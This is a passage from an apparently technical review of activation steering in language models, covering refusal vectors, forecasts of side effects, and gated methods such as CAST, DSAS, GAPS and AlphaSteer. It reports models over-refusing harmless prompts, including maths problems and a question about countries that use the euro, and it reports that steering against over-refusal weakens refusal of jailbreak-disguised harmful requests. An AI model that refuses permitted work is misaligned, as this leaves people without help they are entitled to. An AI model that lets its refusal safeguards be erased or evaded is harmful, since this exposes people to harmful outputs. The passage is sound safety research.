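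The standard recipe partly mixes harmfulness with refusal. Its harmful prompts are both dangerous and mostly refused, while its harmless prompts are neither, so the vector can include either difference. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, try to isolate refusal by subtracting the average for harmful prompts that the model answers from the average for harmful prompts that it refuses. This removes much of the difference in content, but some probably remains, since a model is likely to refuse the more blatant requests. Even a purer refusal vector would cause the model to refuse a question about closets if it were added there. Kwon and colleagues therefore combine their vector with a test for when to steer.

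### A direction for generally harmless behaviour

Refusal is also different from the polite, harmless manner of a typical chat assistant. The "assistant axis" may represent this manner. It is the difference between a model's activations when it acts as its default assistant and when it plays other characters. Zhong and Li measured its cosine similarity with the refusal direction as −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B. Cosines with a random direction were below 0.05. Adding the refusal direction therefore moves the model only slightly along the assistant axis, away from the default assistant.

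The assistant axis is only a rough stand-in for harmlessness, because it also includes whatever else distinguishes the default assistant from other characters. A small cosine between two directions also doesn't prove that they have separate effects. In Llama, the compliant persona direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, yet steering towards that persona cut refusal of harmful prompts from 97% to 2%.

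### Which components carry the refusal

Cheng and colleagues traced how the refusal vector spreads through the layers above the point of injection. They treated the model as a network of connections between attention and feed-forward parts, and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference between steered and unsteered answers. They then kept only the most important connections steered and reset the rest to their unsteered values. About 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, measured by how strongly the model preferred the steered next token to the unsteered one.

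Over-refusal is not limited to vectors built from a difference of means. In Gemma and Llama, vectors built that way and by two training methods all made the models refuse 97% to 100% of Alpaca instructions. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through largely the same connections, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more between a smaller and a larger set. The connections identified for one vector also worked for the others.

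Cheng and colleagues disabled different effects of steering and counted how many Alpaca instructions the models still refused, to separate the role of attention patterns (which tokens a head attends to) from that of values (what the head passes on).

| Intervention during refusal steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Freeze attention patterns | 97% | 86% | 93% |
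| Freeze attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Subtract the vector before attention values | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| Subtract the vector before feed-forward parts | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing means replacing the steered quantity with its value in an unsteered run. The tests in the last two rows remove only the vector's direct contribution and leave the indirect changes that build up through other layers. On average across these tests and tests of the reverse steering on harmful prompts, freezing the attention patterns reduced performance by only 8.8%, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%.

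Harmless wording therefore offers little protection, since the vector mostly changes what the heads pass on, wherever they are looking. For a head with combined value and output matrix W_OV, the vector s directly contributes a multiple of

(s ⊙ γ)W_OV

where γ contains the fixed weights of the normalisation and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The prompt can change the size of this contribution but not its direction. When Cheng and colleagues looked up which words these contributions promote, one head in Gemma consistently gave words similar to "forbidden". Others gave words related to harm, such as "malignant", so the vectors seem to carry some harmfulness as well as refusal.

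A small part of the vector produces most of the steering effect. The team set to zero the coordinates that contributed least to refusal relative to their size, and most of the effect remained with about 85% of the coordinates removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Removing about 40% at random also weakened the effect only slightly. In an extreme case, the team kept only 9 of the 3,072 coordinates in Llama's difference-of-means vector, and the success of reverse steering on a benchmark of harmful requests fell by only about 5%.

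Trimming a vector this way doesn't cure over-refusal, because the study judged success partly by whether the trimmed vector still made the model refuse harmless Alpaca instructions. Trimming might reduce other kinds of drift, such as changes in style, because the trimmed vector changes far fewer coordinates. The study tested only refusal, at one layer per model, so the results may not hold for other concepts, such as cooking.

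### Would more directions make refusal more selective?

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are enough to control refusal, which is different from the number of coordinates in each vector. They used three methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from 200 contrasting examples, and tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They counted a set of directions as sufficient if adding them caused refusal, erasing them prevented it, and further directions brought little improvement.

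They tested addition on 50 harmless queries, with three sampled answers to each. An LLM judge counted a success when the answer was both a refusal and coherent:

steerability = share of answers with M = 1 and Q = 1

where M = 1 if the answer refuses and Q = 1 if it is coherent. They also chose the layer and coefficients that worked best on a validation set. As in the standard selection procedure, a perfect score means refusing every harmless query.

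With directions built from harmful and harmless prompts, a single direction came close to the best score, and more directions added little. The addition test could hardly show a need for several directions, though. Adding k directions with fixed coefficients gives

h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_k v_k

and the added terms sum to one fixed vector. Extra directions only give the search more vectors to choose from, and every prompt still receives the same push. Erasure is a better test because removing five directions takes away more than removing one can. Here too, one direction was enough to suppress refusal of harmful queries.

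Wang and colleagues also built directions for refusal in general. They prompted a model to write both a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmless query. Even five of these directions failed to control refusal reliably. Erasing them didn't work in Llama and made Qwen's answers less coherent. The directions for safety refusals didn't help much either when the model was refusing because it had been instructed to refuse everything.

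A model can therefore produce similarly worded refusals through different internal mechanisms. When the standard vector makes a model refuse a question about closets, the model is probably misapplying a safety refusal rather than acting as if an operator had told it to decline all requests. The study does not test this directly, and it covers only two fairly small models.

Using a more specific refusal direction doesn't seem to solve the problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals. Directions for safety and content-policy refusals were more similar to one another than to those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering with any of them led to the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. SAE features suggest this may be because all the refusals share a core of features, while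 other features shape the style of each kind. Choosing a category may therefore affect how the model refuses more than which prompts it refuses. Methods such as CAST and AlphaSteer instead make steering depend on the input.

### Steering away from over-refusal

Operators can also steer in the opposite direction, to make an overcautious model answer borderline requests. Goyal and Daumé tested whether this correction affects anything else. Besides general specificity (fluency and unrelated abilities), they measure two further kinds:

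- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives, in this case the refusal of requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unfamiliar or adversarial wording.

The experiments covered five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The robustness test combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In the main experiment, the training examples included refusals of harmful requests so that the methods would learn to preserve them. The table shows the changes for the difference of means, in percentage points.

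| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with borderline prompts (PHTest) | +8 | +10 | +32 | +18 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | −7 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | −4 | −2 | −8 | +4 |
| Safety on harmful requests with jailbreaks | −28 | −16 | −15 | −16 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all four models, even though the first three rows look like a successful correction. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from an already weak 55% to 27%. This method caused no statistically significant change in general ability, and only the smaller Llama became significantly less safe on plain harmful requests.

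The other methods had the same problem to varying degrees. For example, partial orthogonalisation takes the over-refusal direction, removes its component along the direction for genuine refusals, and erases the resulting direction from the activations. This preserved safety fairly well on plain harmful requests, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. Removing the overlap between the two directions evidently doesn't protect every prompt the model should refuse.

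A constant shift can produce this pattern. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 on every prompt.

| Prompt | Refused without steering | Refused with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Borderline but harmless | 27% | 5% |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 62% | 18% |
| Plainly harmful | 99% | 95% |

In this invented example, the chance of refusal hardly changes for prompts at the extremes, because the model was already almost certain to refuse or to comply. It changes a lot for prompts in the middle, both harmless requests that look dangerous and dangerous ones that look harmless. A history exam question is at the neutral end, so a test of general knowledge would not detect the loss of safety.

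Goyal and Daumé found something similar when they plotted the two main directions of variation in Qwen2.5 7B's activations at layer 20. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that increases compliance with borderline prompts can therefore also increase compliance with disguised harmful requests. The plot supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because two dimensions leave out most of the activation.

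The way Goyal and Daumé chose the coefficient may also have made the related behaviour look safer than the jailbreak results. They picked the value with the largest gap between compliance on borderline prompts and compliance on plain harmful ones. This favours coefficients that keep the model safe on plain requests, but it doesn't test jailbreaks. Including jailbreaks in the selection might narrow the difference, although they caution that the gain may not extend to new attacks.

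The problem occurs outside refusal too. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models became more faithful to relevant texts, stayed fluent, and still answered from memory when there was no text. But irrelevant text misled them more easily.

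## Can drift be forecast before steering?

Ong and colleagues had to steer each model and score its answers to fill in their cross-effect matrix. An operator choosing between vectors would rather know in advance which behaviours each one is likely to disturb. The usual shortcut is to compare the steering vector with the direction of a behaviour the operator wants to protect.

### The cosine check

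The comparison uses cosine similarity:

cos(v_A, v_B) = (v_A · v_B) / (‖v_A‖ ‖v_B‖)

The cosine of the angle between two steering vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. An operator who wants shorter answers might find that the vectors for brevity and empathy have a cosine near 0, and conclude that steering towards brevity will not affect empathy.

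Swapping A and B doesn't change the formula, so the check gives the same forecast for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. The actual effects can differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. Any symmetric measure would predict the same direction for both, so it would get at least one wrong.

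Among the pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs, depending on the model. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because across 200 random splits of the prompts, 95% to 100% of these opposite-sign pairs kept both signs in each half.

Asymmetry alone doesn't explain why cosine similarity performs so badly. A symmetric measure has to get one sign wrong in each opposite pair, but those errors make up 9% to 13% of the signs in this group, so it could still get about nine in ten right.

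Ong and colleagues tested how well cosine predicts side effects by leaving out one behaviour at a time, fitting a straight line from cosine to side effect on the remaining pairs, and predicting the effects involving the missing behaviour. Raw cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance on the three models. Whitened cosine, which corrects for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction, explained 22% and 23% on the two Gemma models but did worse than raw cosine on Qwen2.5-7B. Neither variant explained more than 23% on any model, and an operator would have to measure the side effects first to know which variant to use.

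Vectors for harmless concepts can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, and a vector's overlap with the refusal direction does not reliably predict when this will happen.

### Removing the overlap

If overlap between vectors caused the side effects, making the vectors orthogonal should remove them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with vectors for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models with the original vectors and with versions made exactly orthogonal. An LLM judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows the absolute difference in ratings between positive and negative steering, averaged over the five steered traits.

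| | Llama, original | Llama, orthogonal | Mistral, original | Mistral, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the steered trait | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest change in another trait | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Even when the cosine was zero, the largest side effect was about as big as the intended effect. Taking the largest of four changes favours high values, and some of the interference may come from the judge, which could rate one hostile answer as both less agreeable and more neurotic. Fluency also fell with the adjusted vectors. Still, the results don't support treating a cosine of zero as a sign of safety.

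Overlap sometimes predicts drift correctly. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness also raised carelessness, as the positive correlation between the two traits suggested it would. The increase in carelessness was 18% of the increase in nervousness. This example covers only one pair of traits.

### Detecting a behaviour and producing it

Another weakness of the cosine check is that it compares two directions that produce behaviours, while a forecast must predict whether the first vector will make the second behaviour appear. The direction that best detects a behaviour in a model's activations may differ from the one that best produces it.

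In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) describe an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with the feature's direction makes the model write the digits of years, because a year usually comes next.

In broader tests, too, the directions that detect a concept differ from those that steer it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding the side effect of steering constant. The best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reported that directions that detected values in Llama 3.1 8B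 had an average absolute cosine of only 0.025 to 0.037 with those that steered the same values, where about 0.012 would be expected for two random directions in that model.

### The propagation forecaster

Ong and colleagues therefore represent the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour by different vectors. Their forecaster has three parts:

1. The steering vector v for the behaviour that the operator wants to change.
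2. A linear map W, which predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the steered layer. On Gemma-3-4B, it runs from layer 16 to layer 20.
3. A probe r for each behaviour that might be affected. This is a vector whose dot product with the later activation predicts the judge's score for that behaviour.

The team fitted W and the probes to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. If the later activation is approximately Wh plus a constant, adding αv at the steered layer changes it by αWv. The probe's prediction then changes by α⟨Wv, r⟩, where the angle brackets mean a dot product. With the common scale left out, the forecast is

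⟨Wv, r⟩

A positive value predicts that the behaviour will increase, and a negative value that it will decrease.

In a two-dimensional example, let the steering vector for thoroughness be (1, 0) and the one for uncertainty disclosure be (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. For simplicity, let each behaviour's probe equal its steering vector. Suppose the layers between the steering layer and the probes turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.6) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1).

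| Steered towards | v | Wv | Forecast for thoroughness | Forecast for uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | +1 | +0.6 |
| Uncertainty disclosure | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | +1 |

The forecaster predicts that steering toward thoroughness will raise uncertainty disclosure and that steering toward uncertainty disclosure will lower thoroughness. Steering Gemma-3-4B produced both effects. The cosine of the two vectors after the map would not reproduce this difference, because it is 0.08 whichever behaviour the operator steers.

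The map is fitted to how activations at the two layers vary together in ordinary text, but steering may push activations in directions that are rare in such text. The fitting method, ridge regression, also shrinks the map's response in those directions, so the forecaster may predict little change for an unusual vector that has a strong effect.

### Tests on held-out behaviours

The team tested the forecaster on held-out behaviours. In the first test, they held out a steered behaviour and predicted how steering it would affect all the others. In the second, they held out an affected behaviour and predicted how every steering vector would change it. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. Each cell below gives the correlation for a held-out steered behaviour, then for a held-out affected behaviour.

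| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| Probe without the map, ⟨v, r⟩ | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Propagation forecaster, ⟨Wv, r⟩ | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.37 |

The forecaster's correlations (0.27 to 0.39) were higher than raw cosine's (0.14 to 0.28) in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five. Its lead over whitened cosine was significant in four.

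These correlations are modest. Given two behaviours, the forecaster picked the one with the more positive change 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect forecaster to a correlation of about 0.79 to 0.91. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably in unsteered text. On all 67 behaviours, the forecaster's correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30, and on Gemma-3-12B it did slightly worse than the probe without the map.

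Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When the team steered the model and gave the probes the true change in activations, the correlations were still only 0.27 to 0.45. Probes refitted to steered data reached 0.65 to 0.70 on new steered behaviours. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract. This fits the evidence that detecting a behaviour and producing it involve different directions.

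### Direction is easier to forecast than size

The forecaster does better at predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall, provided the predicted change is large. Among the tenth of predictions with the largest forecast effects, 68% to 78% had the right direction. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time.

Raw cosine's top predictions, however, were right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on the three models, compared with 68%, 78% and 71% for the forecaster's. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster's clearer advantages are that it ranks better overall and covers more behaviours. It needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, whereas the cosine check needs a working steering vector for that behaviour too.

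The forecaster's top predictions also miss most of the large effects. If 100 of 1,000 pairs of behaviours had large side effects, flagging the top 100 predictions would catch about 20 of them, with the right sign for 18 or 19. Flagging the top 500 would catch about 65, compared with 50 from picking 500 pairs at random.

A simpler method, ranking behaviours by their average change under the other steering vectors, finds the largest effects better than the forecaster does. Ong and colleagues took each method's five highest-ranked behaviours for each new vector. Between 42% and 54% of the simpler method's picks had large effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecaster's. The identity of the affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while the identity of the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%.

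Some behaviours change easily. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five vectors for different traits all mainly made the model act more autonomously. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but their own traits by only 0.52 and 0.40.

Neither ranking shows how many points a behaviour would change on the judge's scale. The forecaster leaves out the common scale, and its values are only meant for ordering behaviours. An operator who needs empathy to fall by no more than 0.2 points can't check that limit without steering the model.

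### Choosing between vectors

An operator who only needs to know which of several vectors will cause the least drift overall can get a rough answer from the length of the propagated vector, ‖Wv‖. Its rank correlation with a vector's total side effects was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. But the team had used smaller coefficients for more disruptive vectors, which complicates the comparison. Adjusting for the coefficient lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer clearly different from zero. The adjustment probably removes some of the real relationship as well.

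In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to do the same for SAE features, using 300 from each of four models. The predictors included how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features and how strongly it directly affects the logits. To measure the side effects, Duan steered the last token of short Wikipedia passages and counted how many features changed at a later layer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts ranged from 0.38 on Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 on Llama 3.1 8B.

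On new text, steering the Llama features that this method had rated clean changed about a quarter fewer other features, relative to the effect on the output, than steering those it had rated messy. On Gemma the reduction was only 4%. The best single predictor also differed between models, so an operator would have to steer some features on each model to refit the method. Because Duan steered only one token and counted the internal features that changed, the results don't show how much a written answer would change.

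Chalnev and colleagues used a forecaster to design better vectors instead of choosing among existing ones. They measured how 50,000 steering vectors changed the SAE features in generated text, then trained a linear function to predict those changes. They used this function to build vectors for nine targets, such as London, weddings and anger. The best combined score for target and coherence averaged 0.36 for these vectors, compared with 0.22 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.13 for ordinary SAE directions. All the answers began with "I think", which leaves the subject open, so the experiment did not test drift on unrelated prompts.

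### What an operator can rely on

For a single vector, measuring the side effects directly is probably better than forecasting them. Ong and colleagues used 1,920 answers per vector to build the cross-effect matrix, about as many as they needed to train the forecaster, and the measurements are far more reliable than the forecasts. Forecasting starts to save work when there are dozens of candidate vectors, because the same set of probes and the same map can be used for all of them.

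An operator who has already measured many vectors on the same model can do better by looking up the most similar one and assuming that the new vector will have the same side effects. This gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.52 for new steered behaviours. Adding the forecast raised the correlations, for example from 0.52 to 0.55 on Gemma-3-12B.

The forecaster is therefore mainly useful for deciding which behaviours to test first, starting with the largest predicted changes. Behaviours with small predicted changes still need testing, especially those related to safety. On the four core safety behaviours, the correlation was only 0.18 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 on Qwen2.5-7B, and these estimates are noisy because they come from so few behaviours.

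The formula ⟨Wv, r⟩ has no term for the prompt, so it cannot predict which unrelated prompts a vector will affect. A vector for giving examples gets the same forecast whether the user asks for a maths lesson or the spelling of "rhythm". The operator still has to steer the model on both prompts to find out which answers will change.

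## Can steering be confined to the inputs it is meant for?

A fixed vector acts on every prompt, but steering strength can also depend on the prompt. Some methods switch the vector on and off or scale it according to what the model is processing. Others replace it with a transformation that barely shifts the activations on benign prompts. A third group still steers every prompt but chooses the change in activations that should disturb the fewest other features.

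### Switching the vector on and off

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) uses two vectors. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, combine a behaviour vector v, which makes the model refuse, with a condition vector c, which helps to detect harmful prompts:

h′ = h + f(s) · αv

Here s is the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c. The function f is 1 if s is past a threshold and 0 otherwise. Because the projection lies on the line through c, s equals the absolute cosine similarity between h and c, before a small non-linear adjustment used in practice. Once the condition is met, the program steers every later step of the answer.

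To build c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, and took the main direction of variation in the activations. They then searched for the layer, threshold and comparison (above or below) that best separated the two sets. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, the best rule was to steer when s at layer 7 fell below 0.048, because harmful prompts were less aligned with c at that layer than harmless ones.

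The test used 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, unsteered | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless prompts refused, unsteered | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Without the condition, the same refusal vector increased refusals across all kinds of prompts, as fixed refusal vectors usually do. In one example, the smaller Qwen 1.5 Chat model declined to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition, it answered, although it incorrectly listed the European Union as the first country.

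The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, and CAST did much worse on other benign tasks. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AlphaSteer* on three newer models, using two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. The models solved between 44% and 96% of the problems without steering, but none with CAST. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate mistaking maths problems for malicious prompts.

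Gate errors can't fully explain CAST's loss of accuracy on GSM8K. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed refusal vector applied without a gate still left accuracy at 65%. A gate can only prevent steering on some inputs, so the vector used with CAST must have been more damaging than the fixed one.

The gate also seems to have missed one family of jailbreaks entirely. Qwen2.5 7B resisted 25% of these attacks with or without CAST, and all of them with the fixed vector. These results come from a team testing a rival method, and a more carefully tuned gate might do better. Still, they show that a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of benign prompt may not hold for another.

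### What a false alarm costs

A gate with a false-alarm rate of 2%, close to what CAST added on Alpaca instructions, would wrongly steer 200 out of 10,000 benign prompts. That is 98% fewer than without a gate, but those 200 would still be steered at full strength. If the vector makes the model refuse nearly every prompt it is applied to, the model would refuse almost all 200.

If the traffic also includes 100 harmful prompts and the gate catches 90 of them, it steers 290 prompts, of which 69% are benign. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, only about 2% of the prompts steered by the same gate would be benign. Lee and colleagues chose their threshold on balanced data, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught. An operator with mostly benign traffic would probably want a stricter threshold, which would miss more harmful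 prompts.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each message in a benign 20-message conversation independently has a 2% chance of triggering the gate, about a third of such conversations will contain at least one wrongly steered answer.

In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If 200 of the 10,000 benign prompts are maths problems and the gate opens on all of them and on no other benign prompts, the false-alarm rate is still 2%. But the model has become useless for maths, rather than occasionally giving any user an odd answer. An operator therefore needs the false-alarm rate for each kind of task.

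A gate can separate some topics more easily than others. Lee and colleagues also reversed the comparison, so that a model refused everything except one topic. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions and, across the five topics they tried, improved the further a topic lay from the others in a sentence-embedding space. A gate for a cooking vector should likewise make most of its mistakes on questions about related topics, such as nutrition or shopping, and few on unrelated ones, such as closets.

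### Scaling the push at each token

A gate doesn't have to be all or nothing. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) propose in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, gives each token a value g between 0 and 1 and moves its activation that fraction of the way to its steered value. For an added vector, this amounts to

h′ = h + g(h) · αv

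The value g comes from a logistic regression probe, trained at each steered layer to distinguish activations on unwanted text from activations on neutral text. The neutral examples form a control set separate from the examples of desired behaviour, which matters when that behaviour is narrow. To steer a model from discussing bananas towards refusing, for instance, the operator also needs ordinary sentences about other subjects, so that the probe can learn which inputs should not be steered. The team matched these sentences closely to the banana ones, for example by pairing the scientific name of the banana plant with that of the domestic cat, so that the probe had to learn the subject instead of the sentence form.

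A soft gate that stays nearly closed on benign prompts can cause less drift than a hard gate that occasionally opens on them. KL divergence grows with the square of the steering strength when that strength is small, so a gate value g of 0.02 on every benign token leaves about 0.04% of the ungated divergence. A hard gate that opens fully on 2% of benign prompts leaves an average of 2%, which is 50 times as much.

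The banana experiment includes an unrelated prompt, the opening of a fairy tale. Without steering, the model continued with an old man who lived in the forest. With a difference-of-means vector applied at every token, it wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class. With DSAS, which gates the vector, it wrote about an old man with many children, at twice the global strength. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the ungated vector still produced bananas. DSAS removed them, but the text was hardly usable because it described the monkey as living in a text file. The comparison shows one continuation for each prompt and method.

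Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered models away from toxic language. For each method, they chose the setting that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%. The table gives toxicity scores in per cent.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
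| Difference of means at every token | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

DSAS improved on ungated steering in all three models, but CAST and AlphaSteer did not always do so. On Gemma, both left more toxicity than an ungated vector held to the same limits. CAST caused no collapse here, since Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.3% on MMLU with CAST and 74.2% without it.

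Every method in the table was allowed the same loss of capability, and most used a good part of that allowance, so the table does not show that DSAS reduces drift. The gate allowed stronger steering with roughly the same damage. With the larger Qwen model, perplexity was 11.12 without the gate and 11.02 with it. An operator could instead keep the steering strength fixed and use the gate to reduce drift.

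If a DSAS probe can't separate the two sets, its output stays near 0.5 and every token is steered at about half strength. The method then amounts to weaker unconditional steering. DSAS also trains its probes on averages over whole sentences but applies them to single tokens, because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic.

### Choosing coordinates as well as tokens

When DSAS or CAST does steer a token, it adds the whole vector. GAPS, which Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) describe in *GAPS*, also chooses which coordinates of the activation to change:

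h′ = h + α · g(h) · (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Both masks consist of zeros and ones, so they switch individual coordinates of v on or off. The first, m_sep, is fixed in advance and keeps a coordinate only if its values reliably differ between examples of wanted and unwanted text. With 700 examples of each, a coordinate is kept if its value is higher in a random unwanted example than in a random wanted one either less than 39% or more than 61% of the time.

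The second mask, m_post, changes at every generation step. It models each coordinate's values with one bell curve for wanted text and another for unwanted text, and steers the coordinate only if its current value fits the unwanted curve better. Suppose the curves have equal widths, with means of 0 for wanted text and 2 for unwanted text. The mask then steers a coordinate with a value of 1.6 but not one with a value of 0.4, which is closer to the wanted mean.

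Fereidouni and colleagues used the same limits on capability loss. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of toxic continuations was 6.52% without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with both DSAS and GAPS. Adding GAPS helped less in Qwen 3 1.7B, where the share fell from 4.06% with DSAS to 2.32% with both. They also tried to remove seven everyday concepts, such as "baby" and "church", but with both methods the concept score was still 53% to 59% of its unsteered value.

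The second mask treats wanted and unwanted text as equally likely, which is a poor assumption for unrelated prompts. In the example with means 0 and 2, let both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The mask then steers the coordinate whenever its value exceeds 1, which happens on 16% of wanted text and 84% of unwanted text. If the operator sets the assumed share of unwanted text to 1%, the cut-off rises to 3.3, and the mask acts on only 0.05% of wanted text but also only 10% of unwanted text. The token gate g limits the damage from false alarms, since an open mask has no effect when g is near zero. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest adjusting the assumed proportions but leave it to future work.

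### A push that vanishes on benign prompts

AlphaSteer dispenses with the separate gate. Sheng and colleagues replace the fixed refusal vector r with a matrix Δ multiplied by the activation:

h′ = h + αΔh

They want Δh to be zero for benign prompts and equal to r for harmful ones. Let H_b be a matrix whose columns are the activations of benign training prompts, taken at the last token. The first condition is

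ΔH_b = 0

This means that every row of Δ must be orthogonal to every benign activation. The directions with this property form the null space of H_b. To find them, the method computes the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ and keeps those with an eigenvalue of zero, as the columns of a matrix Û. The matrix

P = ÛÛᵀ

projects any activation onto the null space. Writing Δ as Δ̃P guarantees the first condition whatever Δ̃ is, because PH_b is already zero.

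The second condition is used to fit Δ̃. With harmful activations as the columns of H_m, and a matrix R that repeats r in every column, Δ̃ minimises

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + ρ‖Δ̃P‖²

The last term, weighted by ρ, discourages overfitting. This is ordinary regularised regression, so it has an exact solution and needs no gradient training.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the benign training activations are (2, 0) and (3, 0). Their null space is the vertical axis, so P keeps the second coordinate and deletes the first. Suppose also that the only harmful activation is (2, 1), the refusal vector r is (−1, 2), and ρ is zero. P turns the harmful activation into (0, 1), which Δ must map to r. The second column of Δ is therefore r, and the first is zero. For any activation h, Δh is the second coordinate of h times r.

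| Prompt | h | Push Δh |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, like the training set | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful, from the training set | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Benign but somewhat unfamiliar | (2, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Benign and very unfamiliar | (2, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| Benign, unfamiliar in the opposite direction | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The guarantee covers only activations that are combinations of the benign training activations. A benign prompt whose activation is not such a combination can get half the refusal vector, twice that vector, or a push away from refusal.

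The same thing happens in high dimensions. Since every column of R is the same vector r, the exact solution always takes the form

Δh = (w · h) r

where w is a fixed vector inside the null space. AlphaSteer therefore adds the ordinary refusal vector, scaled by a linear score that is fitted to be 0 on benign prompts and 1 on harmful ones. The score has no threshold and no upper limit. An unfamiliar prompt is safe if it differs from the training set in directions unrelated to w. It is at risk if it differs in the way that harmful prompts do, as a question about killing a computer process might.

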